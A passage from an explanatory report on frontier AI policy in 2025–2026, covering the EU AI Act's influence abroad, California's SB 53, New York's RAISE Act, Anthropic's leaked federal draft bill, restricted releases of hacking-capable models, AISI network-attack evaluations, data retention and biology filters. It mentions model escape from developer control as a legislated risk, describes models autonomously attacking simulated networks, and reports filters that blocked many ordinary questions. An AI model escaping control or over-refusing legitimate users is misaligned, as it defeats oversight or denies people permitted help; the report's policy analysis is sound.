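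Only 13% of the companies in the study had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, cited the Act. About 96 of the companies citing it (47%) were from outside the EU, or roughly 3% of all the companies studied. Of these, about 34 were American. The foundation called the effect "not yet broad-based" and found it strongest where companies had market reasons to comply.

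Hajdari's article opens by stating that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many probably do have one. A software company in California must follow it for the products it sells in Germany. Citing a law that a company must obey in one market does not show that the company follows it in others.

Still, managers thought the Act important enough to cite, and it gives companies in countries without their own AI law a common vocabulary. Non-EU companies that cited it did better than EU companies on basics such as having a clear AI strategy and board oversight. But the data come from public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, and the foundation did not inspect what the companies' systems do. Only 12.4% of all the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions. The Brussels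 Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece largely sympathetic to the Act, also distinguishes influence from impact.

The sample also consists mostly of companies that use AI rather than build frontier models, so a bank's mention of the Act in its annual report, for example, is not evidence of whether OpenAI would delay a dangerous release.

### How much other governments copied

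The de jure effect should be easier to check, because laws are public. Five countries often cited in this debate differ considerably in how closely they followed the EU.

| Country | Law or bill | What resembles the EU Act | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | Levels of risk, checks on high-risk systems, labels on AI-made content | Combines the rules with state support for the industry |
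| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems, transparency | No outright bans or compulsory outside audits; fines of up to ₩30 million |
| Brazil | Bill that passed the Senate in December 2024 | Categories of excessive, high and lower risk | Industry pressure weakened some high-risk rules before the lower house took it up |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in 2022 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025 |
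| Japan | AI promotion law passed in May 2025 | Little beyond a general concern with risk | No fines; relies on voluntary cooperation |

Of the five, Vietnam comes closest to copying the EU's rules. South Korea borrowed the idea of sorting systems by risk but very little of the EU's enforcement. South Korea's maximum fine is about €21,000 by the think tank CEPA's conversion, roughly one seven-hundredth of the €15 million that the EU can demand from even a small model developer. Rival companies had copied Anthropic's safety framework in a similarly partial way.

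CEPA analyst Anda Bologa offered several reasons for the weak response in 2025. The Act is hard to follow even for EU lawyers, and it arrived before international bodies had settled on an approach. It also makes companies pay for checks before they can sell anything, while Britain and Japan let them release a product and monitor it afterwards. Bologa found that some countries followed the EU more closely. Peru had passed two laws similar to the EU's, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Norway, which is in the EU's single market but not the EU, is adopting the Act itself. Switzerland preferred to adjust its existing laws to fit a separate Council of Europe treaty.

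GDPR also offered other governments a reward that the AI Act lacks. The Commission can declare that a country's privacy law gives adequate protection, which lets companies move personal data there freely from the EU. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, which is hostile to this process, cites a study finding that such a decision raised digital trade by up to 14%. It regards the process as coercive because poorer countries must adopt rules they had no part in writing. A country that copies the AI Act gets no comparable privilege, and its companies must still prove that each high-risk product complies. The lack of a reward may explain more of the difference than the law's complexity does.

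Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to copy the EU more readily than the United States would. China has instead continued to write its own rules on chatbots and content. Crum thinks DeepSeek's success made Beijing more confident in its own AI industry and less interested in working with other regulators.

Events since 2025 have mostly supported Bologa's argument. Canada's bill had already died when she counted it among the closest to the EU's model, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules that other countries were supposed to copy. Vietnam's law is the main evidence against her argument. Bologa also allowed that a single scandal might lead governments to look for a ready-made law. The incidents with OpenAI's agents are a fair test of this idea, but it is too early to know whether the countries that called for international oversight in September will turn to the AI Act for the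 details.

Another objection is that copying the Act could do harm. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expected the Act to spread and thought its weaknesses would spread too. The Act treats AI much like a toy or a lift, whose risk an engineer can estimate by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by its severity. That works poorly for harms to people's rights, such as many small acts of discrimination that each look minor. The Act also leaves companies to interpret vague requirements for themselves. Weak copying so far has limited the damage Almada and Radu feared abroad. Within the EU's own reach, the thin training-data summaries are a fairly good example of the problem with vague requirements.

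Crum's alternative to a single global rule-setter is what political scientists call experimentalist governance, in which countries facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another, and borrow whatever seems to work. This model fits South Korea's selective borrowing and the EU's own conduct better than the Brussels effect does. The Code's safety chapter calls for developers to have a safety framework close to what Anthropic and METR had proposed in 2023. The Commission describes the chapter's practices as "state-of-the-art", so it was partly writing down what the most careful companies already did.

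That partly supports Amodei's argument, since a company's practice became the basis of rules that apply to its competitors. But the EU adopted the idea after many other companies had, and the Commission's authority over the European market let it bind competitors in a way that no developer could have through sales. Meta never signed the Code, but it must still satisfy the AI Office that it manages the same risks.

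## Company safety policies in American law

While the EU was drafting its voluntary code, California was writing similar practices into a statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. This is unusually direct evidence that a voluntary practice led to a law. However, the legislature credited the major developers as a group, not a single leader, and twelve companies had frameworks by then.

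### The stronger bill that failed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, proposed by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, was much tougher. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, to hire outside auditors and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose model caused deaths or serious damage could have paid up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill.

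OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing model weights, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop the bill's provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred and concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". The request was odd because Anthropic had the first safety framework, which consists of precautions against harm that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic argued that nobody knew which precautions worked best. After legislators softened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

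Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, partly because it targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener's office changed his next bill, SB 53, to match their recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The committee's analysis also names SB 1047 and the EU AI Act as inspirations. Company frameworks were therefore one of several influences on the new law, but its main duty came from them.

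### What SB 53 added to company practice

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Subject | What leading companies already did | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve had published one | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
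| Report on each new model | Common, but xAI's Grok 4 came without one | Publish one by the release date, with summaries of risk tests |
| Serious incidents | Companies mostly chose what to disclose | Tell the state within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from models in internal use | Little public information | Send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months |
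| Staff who report dangers | Policies varied | Provide an anonymous channel and don't retaliate against safety staff |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe much more broadly than the companies do. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused $5 billion in damage, the attack would meet that threshold but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in Anthropic's 2023 definition.

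The attorney general can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Previously, a developer that did so risked little beyond embarrassment. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also limited its exposure by publishing a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it withdrew its promise to pause, which probably changed nothing that California could enforce.

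The law changed little for companies that already published frameworks and test results. It matters more for a company like xAI, which failed to keep its promise to report on Grok 4 and now has a legal duty to report. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. In the earlier invented example of a report on dangerous abilities, copying the leader cost the follower $6 million a year and, when the leader was tiny, gained it only $5 million. Avoiding one maximum fine would let the follower break even on copying, and avoiding a second, for another model released without a report, would make copying worthwhile. A fine of that size would be far too small to make the three-month delay worthwhile.

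SB 53 doesn't require developers to delay a release, and it gives no official the power to stop one. It sets no minimum standard for a safety framework. A developer must describe how it uses outside testers but doesn't have to use any.

### Who wanted less

To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped independent audits from the bill, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises these late changes, which left the new protections covering only employees whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents. Other engineers who discover a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

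*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Much of the open opposition came from trade groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless amended.

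OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. It praised the final law, SB 53, for moving towards a common federal approach, and Meta called it a positive step. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that the law made allowances for start-ups but said that regulating how companies develop AI could entrench the biggest ones.

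Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named among the supporters. In its endorsement, days before the final vote, Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and its main rivals already followed. Anthropic also says it argued for a stronger bill. The endorsement partly supports this, since Anthropic wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. The committee's analysis doesn't attribute particular cuts to the bill to particular companies, so the rest of the claim depends on Anthropic's word.

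### New York moves towards California

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, also started out stronger. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that its definitions were too vague to follow and that large fines for technical breaches could hurt smaller companies, though the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

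*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after industry lobbying. She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. They replaced much of it with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and adopted a similar revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law after Hochul made this deal. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

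New York kept a few stricter terms. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will monitor the developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

California's law gave New York Governor Kathy Hochul a tested text to copy, which helped a second large state adopt company practices. It also gave lobbyists a reason to ask for nothing stricter, and New York lowered its ambitions. Neither law requires a leading company to do much more than it already did, apart from reporting incidents and internal risks.

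### Anthropic's draft for Congress

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for "more serious and binding regulation" than transparency rules. Quartz (2026) reported that it wanted state rules to stand unless Congress matched or exceeded Anthropic's own proposal, and The Next Web reported that the main power it sought for governments was to block dangerous AI deployments. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among congressional offices. Safety advocates thought the bill was much weaker than Anthropic's public positions.

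Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

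The court would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

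Outside evaluators would check developers' models and tell the department about any imminent risk within 72 hours. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The rule on fees wouldn't prevent this, because an evaluator that gives a harsh report may still lose next year's contract.

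The draft would also override state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation of frontier models. States could keep their laws on child safety and civil rights, but their legislatures and courts couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim does think the draft has good provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

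### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Four days after the leak, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as legislative text, and that the draft didn't include everything the company hoped for.

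Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He pointed out that the thresholds came from California law but agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He said the government's blocking power needed safeguards against abuse, but that the test for using it must not be so strict that nobody does.

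Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. A federal court had found that the government punished it for public criticism, and an export control order had forced it to take its Fable and Mythos models offline. A court hearing is a reasonable protection against an official with a grudge, but that doesn't explain why the judge should ignore the evaluators' expertise or weigh the harm on only one side. Mowshowitz would instead let the government take a model down at once and let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court. This would protect the public during the dispute and the company soon afterwards, although even a few weeks offline would be expensive.

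On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that the draft's language on state laws was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that he would personally join the company's lobbying. Congressional offices had asked Anthropic for the text, which suggests that being a leading company brings influence over lawmakers. Anthropic used that influence to offer them something weaker than the main bill they already had.

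### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks and other critics argue that safety rules protect large companies from small ones. Their economic reasoning is sound, because compliance has fixed costs. If frameworks, tests and reports cost a hypothetical $6 million a year, that is 1.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but only 0.015% for one that earns $40 billion. Anthropic also says that SB 53 required little change from it, while the law required more of any competitor that had been doing less.

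The size thresholds remove much of this burden. A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to report serious incidents, though its report on a new model needs little more than contact details, the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A start-up that never trains a model that large has no obligations under the law. Companies just above the revenue threshold have the strongest complaint. The thresholds also leave a safety gap, because training is becoming more efficient and a future model could be dangerous without reaching 10^26 calculations. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January whether to change the definitions.

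The leading companies' positions on these bills don't fit the critics' account very well. If strict rules protected those companies, they should have wanted SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Instead, OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047, and they accepted SB 53 after legislators had narrowed it. Large companies shaped these laws to suit themselves, but mostly by loosening them, which also helped small developers.

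Industry money also went to both sides. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, almost five times its total for all of 2024, but Meta's 2024 spending was still more than three times Anthropic's current annual rate. Spending on elections is larger. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules and campaigned against Bores. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

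The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the leaked draft, which would have replaced state rules that developers don't control with evaluators whom developers choose and pay. Yet Anthropic has supported stricter rules than its competitors wanted. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with both companies about it.

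Supporters of legislation reply that voluntary practices don't bind unwilling developers. A law written partly by the leading companies may favour them, but without one a developer can skip safety tests and still sell to the leading companies' customers. State law also has limited reach. Alibaba's revenue is far above California's threshold, so SB 53 would cover it if it trained a large enough model, but the state's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

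### Where Congress stands

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would license the evaluators and, like Anthropic's draft, override state laws on frontier AI. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

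Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos motivated her to support the bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic influenced her by building a model that alarmed her, which is not the mechanism Amodei describes.

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which will have to be reintroduced if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January. Amodei, who had called for a slowdown in September, outlined his own federal legislation in a second essay in November. Until Congress acts, most of the binding American rules on frontier safety come from a few states.

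## Restricted access to models that can hack

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that moved Trahan to support the FRONTIER Act, and gave it only to vetted organisations that defend software. It was the strongest hacking model at the time, and that same month Anthropic passed OpenAI among the American businesses in Ramp's data. If a market leader's restraint leads rivals to do the same, we would expect OpenAI to have held back its next model too.

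### What Anthropic held back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that became good at hacking because it is good at writing and reasoning about code. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how an attacker could use many of them. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so Anthropic wanted to give them a head start.

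According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to sell models of the same class once it had filters that could block their most dangerous answers. It planned to try those filters on a weaker model first. It also invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry, so it meant the project as an example.

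Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, and kept Claude Mythos 5 for its vetted partners. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Fable's filters block answers in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology, and that in most of these cases the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, at least 95% of sessions never switched to the older model.

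Amodei says the delay lasted about four months, presumably counting from February, when Anthropic already had models of this class. Anthropic said it ended the delay because it had more confidence in its filters. It also had commercial reasons to stop waiting, since it had filed confidentially to go public about a week earlier and OpenAI was already selling a rival model.

### OpenAI was already vetting users

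OpenAI published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Trusted Access programme accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for hacking under its safety framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and ran automatic monitors for suspicious activity. These precautions also hindered legitimate security work, because a request to find flaws in code can come from its owner or from an attacker. Trusted Access let security professionals verify their identity and then work with fewer refusals. Teams that needed more freedom could apply to an invitation-only programme.

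Anthropic therefore can't have given OpenAI the idea of vetting. But the two companies restricted different things. OpenAI sold its model widely and vetted the people who wanted fewer refusals, while Anthropic kept the whole model from the public. A programmer with no interest in security could use GPT-5.3-Codex to build a website but could not use Mythos Preview at all. Anthropic's approach costs far more because it gives up sales to such programmers.

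| Date (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | | Launches Trusted Access with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 7 April | Gives Mythos Preview to vetted partners only | |
| 14 April | | Offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users |
| Late April | | Releases GPT-5.5 generally |
| 7 May | | Starts giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams |
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 generally, keeps Mythos 5 for vetted partners | |
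| Late June | | Limits GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request |
| 6 October | Opens a verification programme with three levels of access | |

A week after Project Glasswing, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse a compiled program for flaws without the source code. At the same time, it expanded Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI had probably started preparing both before Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April, though the announcement may have sped them up.

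Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" only days before OpenAI began releasing its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Machine Herald (2026), which cited TechCrunch. On 30 April he promised to work with the government and the industry on "trusted access for cyber", and Business Today (2026) presented the new model as a response to Mythos. It may well have been one, but OpenAI again restricted the permissive version. It recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 for most security work and reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group of highly verified defenders, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. From June it also required approved users to use phishing-resistant logins.

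By June, Anthropic offered a filtered model to everyone and a less restricted one to people it had checked, roughly as OpenAI had done since February. Anthropic probably didn't copy OpenAI, since it had already promised a verification programme for security professionals in April. Any company that wants to sell a model that can hack, and to help defenders with it, will probably end up with a similar arrangement.

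Google responded by joining Project Glasswing. It got early use of a competitor's model, Mythos Preview, to repair its own software, and its cloud business was one of the services through which participants could use the model. Microsoft and Amazon had the same two benefits. The partners cooperated without giving anything up or having to hold back any model of their own. Open-weight developers such as Moonshot couldn't copy the arrangement.

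### How long the head start lasted

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

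Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts. It passed 71.4% of expert-level exercises in single skills, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. Neither difference is large enough to say which model was better. On 30 April the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but was on general sale, while Mythos was not.

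AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's model may have been somewhat ahead after all, but ten attempts are few. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them on the first attack, Mythos would get six or more of them by chance nearly one time in five.

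The simulations are easier than real attacks because no security staff respond, the model already has access to the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI could conclude only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. The results can still be used to compare two models, since both faced the same test.

Defenders with Mythos therefore had less than a month before the public could buy something close to it. GPT-2 was restricted for about six months before outsiders replicated it. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because it released GPT-5.5 to the public with filters that an attacker had to get round first. But Mythos had found thousands of flaws, and a few weeks is not much time for the people who maintain the affected software to repair them one by one.

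### How 90 days became 30

On 2 June President Trump signed an order on testing advanced models before release. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) connects the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The order names no company, but Mythos was the most prominent such model, and Anthropic had been discussing it with American officials since before the announcement.

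The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit.

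The scheme assumes that a developer will give selected partners access to a dangerous model before anyone else. Anthropic had just done this with Mythos, and OpenAI had a similar arrangement in Trusted Access, so the design probably came from company practice. The government's addition was that it would get access first.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May, but he called it off after technology executives had gathered at the White House, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that he had reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and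 other industry leaders. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he was worried about America's technological edge. The order he signed twelve days later allowed 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the consultations.

For the hypothetical developer whose model would earn $200 million a month, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 saves $400 million. A 14-day wait would still cost it about $93 million, more than the $80 million it stood to gain by waiting. The real cost may be lower, because a company can run its own final tests while the government runs others. Still, sums this large explain why developers lobbied over the number of days in a voluntary scheme.

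They were less free than the order suggested. On 12 June, three days after Fable went on sale, the government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, because of vulnerabilities that might allow misuse. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

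During the suspension, the White House asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, while officials were still building the new testing scheme. This was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and announced a preview "for a small group of trusted partners" (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). The Information reported that Altman told staff agreeing was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. He said publicly that the process was not quite "optimal". DW reported that OpenAI thought government control over access should not become the long-term default.

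OpenAI had to decide twice in about two months whether to restrict a new model. In April, after Anthropic's example but without a government request, it put GPT-5.5 on general sale. In June, it held GPT-5.6 back at the government's request. GPT-5.6 was a stronger model, which may have made OpenAI more cautious anyway, but OpenAI's complaints about the process suggest that it would not have waited on its own.

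The June restrictions also affected how other countries saw the practice. Washington cut off foreign users, and some European lawmakers called its power to do so a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. Vetting might have become an international norm if defenders abroad could have joined the scheme. A European or Chinese developer that builds a replacement will not be bound by any American list of trusted partners.

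### The 30-day rule and OpenAI's offer

Objections to how Anthropic released these models also came from outside government. From 9 June, Anthropic required business customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic already stored the data of subscribers to its consumer plans, so the rule affected only organisations with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer keeps nothing. These are often banks, hospitals and law firms with their own legal duties. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned such companies that the rule overrode their existing agreements and that they couldn't opt out.

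There is a serious safety argument for retaining user data, because a filter that looks at one request at a time will miss an attack spread over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks harmless by itself, and a developer has to store some information about them to connect them.

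Some customers still refused. The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, apparently because of the rule, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). Microsoft was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and sells access to Claude through its own cloud, so it had few reasons to be hostile to Anthropic. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

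They did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes. The customer's data stays on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software searches related conversations for signs of misuse. If it finds any, OpenAI receives a short signal giving the type and severity of the problem, but no text, and decides whether to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites The Wall Street Journal's view that this was a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, and Bloomberg's report that Microsoft was among the first testers. OpenAI had published no technical details at that point, so outsiders could not check whether the system worked.

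Anthropic changed course within two weeks. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that also lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Automatic monitoring looks for misuse across conversations and sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention. Anthropic had consulted more than a hundred companies, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important, so it must have started work well before OpenAI's announcement, and its customers probably influenced it more than OpenAI did.

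The episode hurt Anthropic, but both companies ended up watching for misuse across conversations, which OpenAI's system for zero-retention customers had not done before. OpenAI adopted the part of the safeguard that customers could accept and rejected the part that would have lost it sales. Its version may even be better when a customer's own staff are planning an attack, because a warning sent to the customer may achieve little, while OpenAI keeps a signal it can act on. With large companies, Anthropic seems to worry mainly about outsiders stealing their credentials, and a warning to the customer works well against that.

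### Looser filters

A similar argument arose over biology filters, but with less evidence. The claim that rivals advertise looser safeguards rests on the word of Amodei, who has a stake in the matter. The evidence that Anthropic's filters annoyed legitimate users is stronger. Anthropic later rewrote the rules that its biology filter learns from, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it to let through more harmless questions while still generally catching dangerous ones. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic said users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

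An 85% cut means that about 15 of every 100 interventions under the old rules would remain under the new ones. If the new filter misses nothing dangerous, at least 85 of the original 100 had blocked people with ordinary questions. In that case, a rival that advertised a looser filter was mostly offering those people a better product. If the new filter misses some dangerous requests, Anthropic has given up some safety to keep its customers. Outsiders cannot tell from the 85% figure alone which of these happened.

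### Price or safeguards

Fable 5 sold poorly at first, but this doesn't show that its safeguards drove customers away, because it also cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. According to Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*, it accounted for only 11% of Anthropic spending by the businesses in Ramp's data, far less than Opus 4.8. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Fable's price was $10 for every million tokens it read and $50 for every million it wrote. A coding job that read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost $15 on Fable and $7.50 on Opus 4.8. Many companies would choose the cheaper model for routine work even if Fable had no safeguards.

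The June suspension may also have put buyers off. A company that had just rebuilt a product around Fable would have learned that the government could make the model unavailable at short notice, and that Lutnick could do it again.

It would be possible to separate these causes, because they didn't affect all customers equally:

| Type of customer | Higher price | Filters and suspension | New 30-day rule |
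|---|---|---|---|
| Business without a zero-retention agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
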